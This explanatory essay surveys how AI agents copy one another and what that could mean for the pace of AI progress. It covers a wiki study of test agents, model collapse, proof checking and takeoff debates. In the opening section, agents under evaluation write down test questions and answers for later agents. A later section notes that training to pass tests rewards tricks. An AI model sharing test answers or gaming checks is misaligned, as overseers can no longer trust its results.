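A record from 2026 shows what AI agents copied when nobody had given them rules about what to copy. In May and June, agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another on a small public wiki. Each agent had to answer a timed series of questions using figures from public statistics websites, and it remembered nothing after its test ended. Although nobody had asked them to cooperate, agents that were further along wrote down the questions and their answers so that others could prepare.

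In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames. They used the saved edits to reconstruct what each agent could have seen when it wrote, which was mainly the page in front of it and a list of the latest edits. They then examined three choices every agent had to make.

When agents added a note to an existing page they hadn't edited before, 89% of the time they chose a page that appeared in the last 100 edits. A page that accounted for a fifth of those edits had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen. Current visibility mattered far more than past popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of past users, the chance of being chosen rose about eightfold as recent edits rose from one to ten. Among pages with similar visibility, the chance roughly doubled once a page had a few users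 and then stayed flat, even for pages with fifty.

Agents on a wiki made up their own usernames, such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08. The names contained 4,128 pieces like "Scout", but only 256 different ones. If two of the last ten names included "Scout", about two in ten newcomers also used it. The 30 most recent names predicted a newcomer's choice much better than the 30 before them. The names of agents that had written on the same page predicted it better than recent names across the wiki.

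**How to word a note.** The researchers tracked 17 pairs of alternatives, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. The probability that an agent used form A was close to

**a + (1 − a − b)s**

where s is the share of A among the examples already on the page, a is the chance of writing A after seeing only B, and b is the reverse. If a and b are both 5%, an agent that sees A in 80% of the examples will write it 77% of the time. When the majority on the page differed from the majority in recent use elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

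Simple copying models reproduced much of this. For usernames, De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that copied each piece from a recent name 93% of the time and invented a new piece otherwise. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, close to the real 256, and the most common piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432 in the real data. Their models include no measure of whether a page is useful or a name is good.

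Copying clearly helped the agents by drawing them to the same few pages and giving them a shared vocabulary that a newcomer could pick up at once. De Marzo and colleagues worry that it also made the group easy to steer. Whoever wrote first, or wrote while the wiki was quiet, could set a convention for everyone who came later. Someone in a human group may remember an earlier convention, but these agents knew only what was on the wiki.

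However, the study measures conventions, not the accuracy of what the agents shared. It makes sense to use the same label as everyone else even if another would work just as well, so an agent that copied "#4" didn't necessarily copy a wrong answer. A separate study would have to compare the wiki's answers with the correct figures and check whether agents repeated the wrong ones.

The copying may also be weaker than it looks. Groups of agents received the same task at about the same time, so a page could be both visible and useful to many of them at once, and some would have chosen it for its subject. The researchers also had no record of what each agent read, and some agents may have used more than one name. These problems matter less for invented labels such as "#4", which an agent was unlikely to use unless it had seen them.

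### Do models pass on culture without testing it?

Some researchers think that large models are by nature better at passing on what people know than at finding out what is true. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare them to writing, print, libraries and markets, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, and a language model does something similar for text. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is getting help from thousands of earlier job applicants.

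People can also act on the world, notice when their beliefs fail and revise them. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models lack this ability and that more data and computing power won't supply it. They say invented facts are endemic because the models have no concept of truth and falsity. They write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." In Rogers's terms, models would be the copiers and people would be the individual learners.

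They accept that an artificial system could in principle test its beliefs, and say that some robots attempt it, but in 2025 they considered all such systems very far from human abilities. The automated researchers that Anthropic tested are hard to reconcile with this view because they learned from their own experiments, although Anthropic had chosen the problem and built the scoring system that identified their errors. One of the four authors, James Evans, has since co-written the essay that predicts an intelligence explosion from large societies of people and AI agents, so seeing models as cultural technology doesn't rule out rapid progress.

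Their argument is stronger for a model that only writes text. It can repeat a popular error as fluently as a fact, and its training gives it more practice with whatever people write most often. Farrell and colleagues note that this should make models most accurate in familiar situations and least accurate in new ones. A group of copiers most needs somebody to investigate when the situation is new.

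### When models learn from models

The last row of Rogers's table describes a population in which everybody copies. AI systems could move towards this if new models trained mainly on text written by older ones. Random sampling alone could then cause model collapse, the loss of variety that worried Brinkmann and colleagues, even if no model made a factual mistake.

Suppose each new model trains on 100 examples of the previous model's output and reproduces the ideas in them in the same proportions. Variety here means the chance that two random outputs contain different ideas. Two outputs have a 1% chance of coming from the same training example, in which case they contain the same idea. So variety falls by an average of 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. Training on a million examples would make the loss 10,000 times slower but wouldn't stop it.

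Keeping some original data prevents much of the loss. If a share k of the n training examples comes from the original human text each time, the expected variety in the next generation is

**(1 − 1/n) × [(1 − k)²V + (1 − (1 − k)²)V₀]**

where V is the current variety and V₀ is the variety of the original text. The first factor is the chance that two outputs come from different examples. The bracket covers the chance that both examples come from the previous model and the chance that at least one is original.

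| Share of original text, with 100 examples | Variety in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | Falls towards zero |
| 1% | About 66% of the original |
| 10% | About 95% of the original |

Even a little original text helps a lot because it keeps bringing back ideas that earlier models lost. The calculation assumes that developers can tell human text from model output, which gets harder as the two mix online. It also leaves out errors. If each generation got 1% of the remaining correct facts wrong and nobody corrected them, about 39% would be wrong after 50 generations. If each generation also corrected half of its errors, including inherited ones, the share of wrong facts would settle at about 1%.

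Original data helps preserve variety but goes out of date, so an archive of text from 2020 can't teach a model about later events. In the Synapse experiment, one model's practice material could teach another about new events because the researchers had supplied information about them. Material from a model can be useful for training when something outside the model has supplied new information or checked the result.

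### Proofs, code and harder cases

Computers can check some kinds of answers. A formal proof is a series of steps in a language that software can read, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how confident the writer sounded. Mathematicians may need years to find a proof that a computer can check in minutes. Developers can also write tests that run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

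In these fields, AI systems can safely generate and share large amounts of material, most of it wrong, as long as they keep only what passes a check. Model output can then become good training data, because the checker adds information that the model didn't have. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much the same way, since the rules of the game determined who had won each of its 4.9 million games.

People also copy well when software scores the work. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examined contests in which participants could see and reuse one another's code. Half of all entries were at least 90% similar to the leading entry at the time, and only 3.8% consisted mostly of new lines. Participants knew which code was worth copying because the best-performing entry was public. Copying the leader can draw everyone into an approach that can't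 be improved much further, but it rarely spreads code that doesn't work.

The quality of the check matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose AI instances make a million attempts at a problem and 10 are right. A check that accepts every right answer and one in 1,000 wrong ones will pass the 10 right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 1% of the accepted answers will be right. Making ten times as many attempts would not change that percentage. A second check with the same error rate would reduce the wrong answers to about one, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's.

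Proof checkers almost never accept an invalid proof, but they don't check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. If a mathematician mistranslates a question into formal language, an AI system may prove something true but irrelevant. Software tests are weaker because they cover only some of the possible inputs. A program can pass every test and still round refunds the wrong way for a currency the tests left out. Training a model to pass the tests can make this worse because it rewards any trick that satisfies them.

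Many other claims are hard to check. In the version of Rogers's model with selective copiers, checking stopped being worthwhile when it used up 3.2 points, compared with 4 for learning from scratch. Checking a proof takes very little work compared with finding one, but the only way to check a business strategy may be to follow it for several years, which takes about as much work as discovering it. Testing claims about drugs or materials often requires physical experiments, which can be slow. An instance that reads the note about refunds can put through one test refund before it believes the note, but it has no comparable test for a note that customers would pay more for faster delivery.

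## Would this be a second step change, or has AI already taken it?

AI systems that copied one another exactly, kept enough variety and checked what they shared would probably keep getting better. Premise 6 is the stronger claim that they would make a jump like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. This claim rests on an analogy with human evolution that people who forecast AI progress have debated for years, mostly in blog posts and forums rather than journals. Some expect AI to repeat the human jump. Others think AI already made its equivalent when developers began training models on human writing. Still others doubt that human evolution is much evidence either way.

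### What natural selection favoured

Human and chimpanzee brains share most of their machinery, yet only humans have built nuclear power plants. The analogy is that if small changes over a few million years could produce that difference, a small change to an AI system might also make it vastly more capable.

In an influential reply, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that natural selection favoured the chimpanzees that left the most offspring, which they could do without doing science, designing technology or accumulating culture. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but nothing to bring those changes about. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, and someone who passes knowledge to the next generation gains little personally, however much the group gains.

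Christiano thinks AI's usefulness should rise fairly smoothly, because developers select for it throughout. Suppose a bakery instead chooses its recipes only by how long the bread keeps. The taste might hardly change for decades, then improve enormously within a year once the owner starts choosing by taste, because dozens of easy improvements would still be available. A bakery that had chosen by taste all along, as AI developers do with usefulness, would have made those improvements one at a time.

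A smooth change can still be fast. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, replied to Christiano's essay in a published debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them, yet brains that evolved for chipping hand axes, carrying water and outwitting other humans turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering. He concluded that there must be designs in which a small addition brings many abilities at once, whatever selection was favouring at the time.

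He conceded that progress towards general ability should look somewhat different when developers aim for it. But he called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, because Christiano showed only that AI might develop differently and then treated smooth progress as the default. Smooth progress in a design can produce a sudden effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite almost worked but produced no useful power.

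This is a fair criticism of the default, but it lends little support to the argument about AI culture. The jump Yudkowsky describes took place inside individual brains. If he is right about its cause, the closest AI equivalent would be a better model, as on Cantlon and Piantadosi's account. Copying would then only spread the benefits.

### Why don't other animals have culture?

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) divides the relevant abilities into general cognitive skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the general and social skills but seriously lack the cultural ones. Ngo considers three explanations for this and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

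| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| These skills are not very useful until general and social skills are good enough | 40% | Their usefulness could rise abruptly as models improve |
| Natural selection doesn't favour them directly | 45% | Progress should be smoother, because developers can select for them |
| They are too complex to acquire without better general and social skills | 15% | They could develop quickly once the other skills are in place |

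The case for the 40% draws on Lewis and Laland's work on fidelity, in which slightly more accurate copying can make a skill last much longer. Culture could therefore suddenly become worthwhile for a species whose memory and attention had improved slowly. Larger groups might have a similar effect, because they contain more individuals worth learning from.

Christiano's argument depends on the explanation that Ngo rates at 45%. According to that explanation, selection on individuals has trouble getting language started because language is useless to a lone speaker. Listeners also risk being deceived, and speakers may give away useful information and get nothing back. Ngo has doubts because many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar problems, often by starting within families. But his estimate stays fairly high because he finds it plausible that people could breed chimpanzees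 with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

The last explanation is the hardest to judge because nobody has a good measure of how complex a mental skill is. Human infants' ability to learn a language looks sophisticated, and it may have needed a long history of selection for other skills.

By these figures, there is a 55% chance that the correct explanation is one that would allow an abrupt rise in AI. Ngo calls the figures very rough, and after writing the post he was only slightly more inclined to expect very fast progress. One commenter thought he should have shifted further. Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to AI. If Christiano's argument needs both to be true, it has only a 15% chance of being right.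 Ngo replied that he was only answering an objection to an analogy, that the analogy supported just one argument for fast progress, and that by then the discussion had left out most of what matters.

The comments also showed that "simple change" was ambiguous. Some readers thought that if a simple change could give chimpanzees culture, we should expect sudden jumps in AI, since developers might stumble on a simple change too. Ngo explained that he meant a change that moderate selection for early forms of culture could bring about in, say, 100,000 years. He then suggested an easier version of the question. If someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they built one, would the monkeys progress much more smoothly than our ancestors did? Christiano presumably thinks so, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a path similar to our ancestors'.

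### Are developers selecting for culture?

Christiano's reply works only if developers select for this ability. They could overlook it for a long time, as AI researchers overlooked the potential of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo doubts that anyone who hadn't seen an example of cultural learning would have predicted that it would greatly benefit chimpanzees.

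An oversight in AI could also have larger effects than one in most other technologies. If new ideas and computing power each make the other more valuable, an idea that researchers find late, when computing is plentiful, will produce a bigger jump than it would have earlier. Developers also understand little of what training does inside a model, and they may train for whatever is easiest to measure. On the other hand, people can do the parts of a job that an AI system can't, so the system can be useful before its abilities are complete, whereas a serious gap in an animal's abilities can kill it.

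Developers seem to have overlooked learning between AI systems for a while. Most benchmarks give a fresh instance a task and score the result, so a model that left excellent notes for its successors would have scored no better than one that left none. This gives some support to the idea that the ability was neglected and that easy gains remain.

But developers have noticed it now, and the gains so far look more like Christiano's second bakery than his critics' sudden jump. In the experiments with shared memories, scores typically rose by only a few percentage points. These are early systems, and a better one could still produce a jump.

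### Models that started with a library

Cumulative culture is hard to start because, as Henrich explained to Patel, an animal gains little from being good at learning from others who know nothing useful, and a group accumulates little knowledge when its members are bad at learning from one another. He thinks several things helped our ancestors overcome this two or three million years ago. The climate began to change slowly enough that the previous generation's knowledge was still valuable, but too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. Our ancestors already had hands that could use tools. They may also have lived in groups of a few hundred for protection against predators, which would have made it more likely that someone nearby was doing something worth copying.

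Language models were never held back by a chimpanzee-like stage, with neither cultural knowledge nor the ability to absorb it. From the beginning, their developers gave them an enormous library of human writing and trained them to use it. If the human jump came at the moment when cultural skills and cultural knowledge began to reinforce each other, AI has skipped that moment, and we can't use the size of the human jump to predict what happens next.

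This argument depends on the library being roughly fixed, which is a reasonable assumption while people write nearly everything in it. The argument weakens as AI systems add their own knowledge, because their skill at learning and the amount worth learning could then start to reinforce each other, as they did in humans.

### A billion updates, then nothing

Pope (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. "Sharp left turn" is an AI safety term for a sudden leap in AI capabilities that safety methods don't keep up with. In a version for another forum, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope describes the life of an animal species without culture.

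1. A generation is born.
2. Its members learn throughout their lives.
3. They die, and everything they learned is lost.
4. Differences in how many offspring they had slightly change the species' genes.

Culture changed the third step, because some of what people learned outlived them. Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Genetic evolution makes one update in that time. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned reached the next, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

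The figure is very rough, because noticing a noise in the bushes and spreading a gene through a species aren't equal amounts of progress. But the argument depends only on there being a very large gap between how much animals learned and how much they passed on. When culture began to narrow that gap, learning that had been lost started to accumulate.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model and keep it, rather than training millions of models, deleting them all and keeping only a slightly better starting point for the next batch. Researchers have tried nested methods, in which one learning process runs inside another, but the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one. Later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner process.

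Developers usually train each new model from scratch. Reusing the work that went into earlier models would help, but much less than culture helped humans, because each new model takes far more computation than the last. If each takes ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together took only about 11% as much as the newest. If each takes three times as much, the figure is 50%.

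Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He says it could happen if AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, or if they deliberately seek out new data that teaches them useful skills. A pool of instances that ran experiments and learned from the results would be doing the second. He expects both routes to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did in humans, and wants forecasters to study them directly instead of inferring their timing from human evolution.

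### Catching up, then slowing down?

If models are drawing on knowledge that people have already accumulated, their progress might slow when they run out of it. Some writers call this stock of knowledge a culture overhang. Human culture consists of ideas that people were able to learn, pass on and combine, since the others died out. An AI system that learns in broadly the same way as people should absorb those ideas quickly. Beyond what people already know, nobody has yet made the ideas easy to learn, so progress would be slower. People might then find it easier than expected to keep up.

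The overhang depends on what the data contains as well as how much of it there is. If people had recorded everything they did for thousands of years up to 1500, an AI system trained on the recordings would have a vast amount of data, but it would have to work out calculus and germ theory itself.

An overhang can also support the opposite forecast, that a small improvement in learning could produce a large jump, much as Yudkowsky would expect. A model that became slightly better at telling good arguments from bad ones and applying what it reads might suddenly learn much more from the same text. This possibility is more worrying if models have so far used only a small part of what they have read, which is hard to measure.

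Whether progress slows at the frontier probably depends on how easily AI systems can check new ideas. A slowdown should be mildest in mathematics and programming, and most severe in fields that depend on slow experiments or on judgements that take years to test.

### The learning that still goes to waste

Pope's argument is about how developers train models. The waste he describes in animals is easier to find in deployment, where what an instance learns is lost when its context ends unless someone saves it.

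Jan Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* replies to Pope that AI learning is still very inefficient, since GPT-4 forgot between chats what a person would remember. Saved notes and later training on past conversations preserve some of what a model learns in a chat, but still only a little compared with what its instances see.

Suppose a million instances each write 50 tokens a second, as in the earlier estimate of computing needs. Together they would write about 4.3 trillion tokens a day. If their model had trained on 30 trillion tokens, they would match that in a week and write about 50 times as much in a year. Most of this text would be routine or repetitive. If only one token in ten thousand contained a useful new lesson, the lessons wasted in a year would come to about 160 billion tokens, roughly 0.5% of the training data.

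The range is very wide because nobody knows where the useful share lies. Even the top of the range is small compared with Pope's billion updates per generation, although tokens and updates aren't directly comparable. The 0.5% could still matter a lot if it held practical knowledge that nobody had written down, such as how to tell a macrophage from a speck on a slide.

The best case for a further step is that language models began with human culture but have barely begun to build one from their own experience. Patel expects the difference to be dramatic. He told Henrich that people would look like the isolated Tasmanians to future AI systems with the whole internet in context. That would require instances to keep finding things worth adding and to share them in a usable form, and the experiments with pooling show how hard that is.

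### Does anyone know why humans jumped?

Kulveit's main complaint is that Pope misdescribes evolution. Animals pass on more than genes in many ways. Parents teach, mothers affect their young in the womb through hormones, offspring inherit helpful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. In some areas of a monkey's brain, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another animal do the same. Kulveit thinks these mirror neurons could let parents pass a great deal of information to their offspring. He asks why animals that had the means to pass on more learning didn't do so, if it was such an easy gain.

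One answer is that the animals' channels have a limit. Suppose each generation discovers ten useful things, and parents can pass on at most 50. Knowledge rises to 60 items by the sixth generation and stays there for ever. Without the limit, the hundredth generation would know 1,000. Both species pass on what they learn, but only one keeps accumulating. (A shared AI memory that retrieves five notes at a time has a limit of a similar sort, however many notes it stores.)

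The mirror neurons are also weaker evidence than they look. In the experiments with toddlers and apes, chimpanzees rarely copied a demonstrated solution, so they don't seem to copy much, whatever their brains can represent. This supports Pope's claim that little of what animals learned was passed on, but it doesn't explain why humans became so much better at copying.

Kulveit suggests other candidates for what changed, only some of which amount to passing on more information. Fire let our ancestors spend less energy on digestion. Symbols made communication more reliable. Better coordination helps a species even without much individual intelligence, as ants show. Or ideas themselves may have begun to evolve once they could spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, and their evolution then produced many useful things.

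It's hard to tell from modern humans what caused the change, because our genes have been adapting to life with culture for perhaps 10,000 generations. The traits that make us good at culture today may be results of the change rather than causes. Kulveit compares this with dogs. Chihuahuas are far more harmless than wolves, but that doesn't mean dogs began to evolve because some group of ancient wolves was unusually harmless.

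He also imagines a world in which anyone who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that makes them 50% fitter. People there could have plenty of capacity to copy information and still not benefit until somebody found the right string. If human culture took off because of some such discovery, perhaps a feature of language, then the amount of information passed on was never the bottleneck, and nobody could have predicted the takeoff from a graph of it.

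Kulveit thinks the role of culture, if anything, makes sudden changes in AI more plausible. But he is equally sceptical of strong conclusions in that direction, and his criticism applies to Patel as much as to Pope. Patel's prediction of the size of a jump in AI depends on better transmission having caused the human one. If nobody knows what caused it, the human jump still shows how far and fast a species can change, but it doesn't measure the effect of exact copying.

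### You can only start once

Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* makes a similar argument to the forum author who doubted that perfect transmission matters as much as having any at all. Vinding argues that two changes set humans apart from chimpanzees, and that neither can be repeated. We went from no symbolic language to a language that can express physics, and from no cumulative technology to a technology that improves on itself. A future AI system could make our predictions of planetary motion slightly more accurate, but it could not go from no physics to physics, because we have already done that.

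Vinding uses chess to suggest that there may be little room for improvement at the top. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a novice scores about 800 and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. He cites estimates that perfect play would be rated around 3,600. The best human would then be about 2,100 points above the novice and only 700 below perfection. Computers took more than four decades to go from novice to world champion.

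Vinding accepts that chess is a limited game. A gap of 700 points is still large, since the weaker player would score under 2%. Chess also has a best possible move in every position, which limits how well anyone can play, whereas nobody has shown that medicine or engineering is close to a comparable limit.

A simple calculation shows that the idea that only starting counts is partly right. Suppose 1,000 bakers know a recipe, and each generation of bakers replaces the last. The table shows how many bakers know the recipe after 50 generations, if there are always enough apprentices.

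| Apprentices who learn it from each baker, on average | Bakers who know it after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 5 |
| 1.1 | about 117,000 |
| 1.2 | about 9.1 million |

Crossing 1 determines whether the recipe survives, and a culture can cross it only once. But improving from 1.1 to 1.2 still leaves nearly 80 times as many bakers with the recipe. Improvements matter less once everybody who could use the recipe has it, which might take minutes for AI systems with a fast network.

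Humans have also gained large advantages over other humans who had culture. Patel asked Henrich about a group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people who lived in the Near East some 70,000 years ago. Their descendants spread across Eurasia, where Neanderthals and other humans already lived. Henrich said there were no obvious big changes in the group's DNA, and that Neanderthals had larger brains. He thinks institutions that connected separate groups may have helped, perhaps along with bows and arrows, but he stressed that nobody knows. Much later, the Inuit spread across the Arctic with dogs, sleds, boats and bows, and exterminated the Dorset people, who had probably lost some of their own technology as their groups drifted apart.

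These cases suggest that improvements to an existing culture can be decisive, but they don't show that more accurate copying was the improvement. Henrich told Patel that some of the most important innovations in history were institutions and beliefs that got people to cooperate, such as religions with powerful gods who punish wrongdoing. An AI population might gain more from a better way to divide up work or settle disagreements than from copying even more accurately.

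Vinding's account of history also weakens his argument that the leap can't be repeated. He says the leap didn't happen when humans first appeared. Early humans could presumably have learned algebra, but nobody was there to teach it, and the knowledge took thousands of years to build up. If so, most of the distance between chimpanzees and people today comes from growth after culture had started. AI systems that accumulated knowledge faster could eventually open a gap just as wide without repeating the start of culture. But that gap could grow quickly and steadily rather than in one step.

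### Would AI systems need culture at all?

People need to learn from one another partly because brains are limited in size and people die. In the Cultural Brain Hypothesis simulation, an individual with an empty brain of size 100 is certain to die, while ten individuals with empty brains of size 10 each face a 1% risk of death. Spreading knowledge over many small brains is therefore far safer than putting it all in one, and social learning gives everyone access to that knowledge.

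Skull size and aging don't limit AI models. If the cost of a model rose only in proportion to what it learned, there would be no reason to divide the learning among several. Each discovery has to be made once in either case, and teaching it to other models is an extra expense that a single large model avoids. Such a model would still need to learn from people to catch up with them, but after that it might do best to learn everything for itself.

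Large models also get disproportionately expensive, because a model with twice as many parameters, trained on twice as much data, takes about four times as much computing. But developers can keep paying for larger models, and there is no biological limit on a model's size.

A single learner would also have to be in many places at once. A lesson about refunds comes from working on a billing system, and a lesson about macrophages from looking at slides, so a company would still want many instances gathering experience in parallel. If they pooled their lessons by averaging gradients, we could call them a culture or one very large individual. The choice would be mostly one of words, but it affects what we can learn from comparing them with humans. The more completely the instances merge, the less they resemble a society and the more their progress depends on how well a single model learns.

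That kind of intelligence has a rough precedent in nature. Muthukrishna, who led the work on the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, describes two main paths to large brains, a social one taken by humans and an asocial one taken by cephalopods such as octopuses. Most octopuses live for only a year or two, and what each one learns is lost when it dies. An AI system on the asocial path could keep what it learned and keep adding to it, so it could learn much more than an octopus without needing a teacher.

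## How much faster could AI progress become?

Economists have an equation for how quickly researchers find new ideas, and forecasters have adapted it to cases where many of the researchers are AI systems. It gives a rough estimate of how much copying and pooling could speed up research, but the estimate depends heavily on two exponents that nobody has measured well for AI.

### An equation for new ideas

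In a form close to the one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the equation is

**new ideas per year = c × Lˣ × Aʸ**

where L is the amount of research labour, A is the stock of existing ideas and c is a constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If developers can train an equally good model with a third of the computing power, A has tripled.

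The exponent x measures the return to parallel work. If x is 1, twice as many researchers would produce twice as many ideas. Economists usually assume x is below 1, because people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. A thousand times as many researchers would make research about 32 times as fast if x is 0.5, and about 8 times as fast if x is 0.3.

The exponent y describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. At y = 1, a fixed number of researchers would add the same percentage to the stock of ideas every year. In industries from farming to semiconductors, y is well below 1, so steady growth takes more and more researchers.

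This means a single large increase in labour produces a burst of growth that fades. Suppose a field's stock of ideas grows by 10% a year, x and y are both 0.5, and the number of researchers suddenly rises a thousandfold. The stock grows 32 times as fast at first. A year later, the field has nearly seven times as many ideas, and growth has slowed to about 12 times its original rate.

AI systems that learn from one another could change three parts of the equation. Copying raises L. Pooling what they learn could raise x, because instances needn't repeat what others have tried, but x could fall if the copies all have the same hunches. Teaching that takes almost no time could raise y, because new researchers would no longer spend years catching up. Small changes in the exponents have large effects. If pooling raised x from 0.3 to 0.4, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about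 16 times faster instead of 8.

### Thirty-two times as fast, or twice?

In Henrich's formula, the growth of a skill rises with the logarithm of the population, so adding people gives a much smaller gain. The table compares the two, with progress at 1,000 researchers set to 1.

| Researchers | Henrich's formula, no copying loss | x = 0.3 | x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1.9 | 8 | 32 |
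| 1 billion | 2.8 | 63 | 1,000 |

The gap arises because the formulas count different things. In Henrich's model everybody attempts the same skill and only the best attempt matters, which is closer to a thousand agents competing to raise one test score. Jones's equation counts all new ideas and assumes they add up, so it is closer to the case where those agents fix separate inefficiencies in a large program.

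A company could test which formula fits AI research better by varying the number of agents while keeping everything else the same. Small experiments wouldn't settle the question, because going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies progress by 1.8 in Henrich's formula and by 2.0 in Jones's equation with x = 0.3, a difference that would be hard to detect. The difference is larger going from 100,000 agents to a million, which multiplies progress by 1.2 in Henrich's formula and by 2.0 in Jones's equation.

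Past data don't settle it either. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency between 3- and 10-fold. Because all three grew at once, we can't tell from these figures how much of the progress came from having more people.

### What copying cannot speed up

The time needed to run experiments limits how much AI could speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six for thinking and programming and four for running experiments. If AI made the thinking and programming a thousand times as fast but the experiments took as long as before, the project would still take just over four weeks, so it would be only about 2.5 times as fast.

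Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into an example. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint.

The slow part of AI research is often running experiments that need a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its products. A million new AI researchers would have to share the same chips, and would also need chips to run on. They could partly make up for this by choosing better experiments or testing ideas on smaller models. But some improvements work well only in large models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure how far labour can replace computing power, which was inconclusive.

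If 40% of a company's experiments repeat something another AI agent has already tried, sharing the results would let the company run 67% more distinct experiments on the same chips. That would be a valuable one-time gain.

Physical experiments are harder to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, no matter how many copies of a model are available to analyze the results. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that digital scientists would soon need robots for this reason.

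Some steps also have to happen in order. Nobody can use a new model for research until its training has finished. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) represents this as a delay between an improvement in AI and the more productive research that results. If each new model makes research 20% faster, research would be about twice as fast after two years with a six-month delay, and more than four times as fast with a three-month delay. Copying can't shorten the months of training, although it can put a finished model to work in thousands of places within minutes.

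### Where forecasts put sharing

Most published forecasts are based on estimates of the number and ability of AI workers. Forethought calculates that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Forethought expects the growth in AI research to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

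In Jones's equation, 25 times as many researchers would make research 5 times as fast if x is 0.5, or 2.6 times as fast if x is 0.3. Forethought's calculation has no separate term for what the AI researchers learn from one another.

In describing what superintelligence might look like, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, mentions that copies of an AI could share everything one of them learned. But its numbers for how much faster progress could become don't include this effect. They come from Tom Davidson at Forethought, who estimated in 2025 that automating AI research would most likely compress three years of progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one.

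Cunningham and colleagues measure AI labour as K × C^γ, where K is the computing power used to run AI researchers, C is their capability and γ sets how much capability counts. This formula, too, could reflect sharing only indirectly, for instance through a higher C if sharing made each agent more capable. Giving K its own exponent would be a simple way to include sharing directly. The exponent would be above 1 if every extra agent also made the others more useful, and below 1 if agents mostly repeated one another's work.

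Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood, which studies AI safety, guesses about 5 times. It understands a model from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, to imply about 8 times. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it saw from its model Mythos, which would mean about 40 times if staff were really four times as productive. Redwood thinks that figure is far too high. In this comparison, any benefit from AI systems sharing what they learn would already be part of the speed-up in labour.

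The forecasts don't model knowledge sharing separately, but they already include some of its effect. Human researchers read papers, attend seminars and train students, so exponents estimated from human research reflect the effects of human culture. The forecasts leave out only the difference between how well people share knowledge and how well AI systems would, which is the subject of the whole argument.

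### Two years of progress in one

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI research AI itself does. One is an index with levels from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

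Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at level 3 or above, which means at least collaborating with people, on more than 90% of the work, and at level 5 on none of it. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

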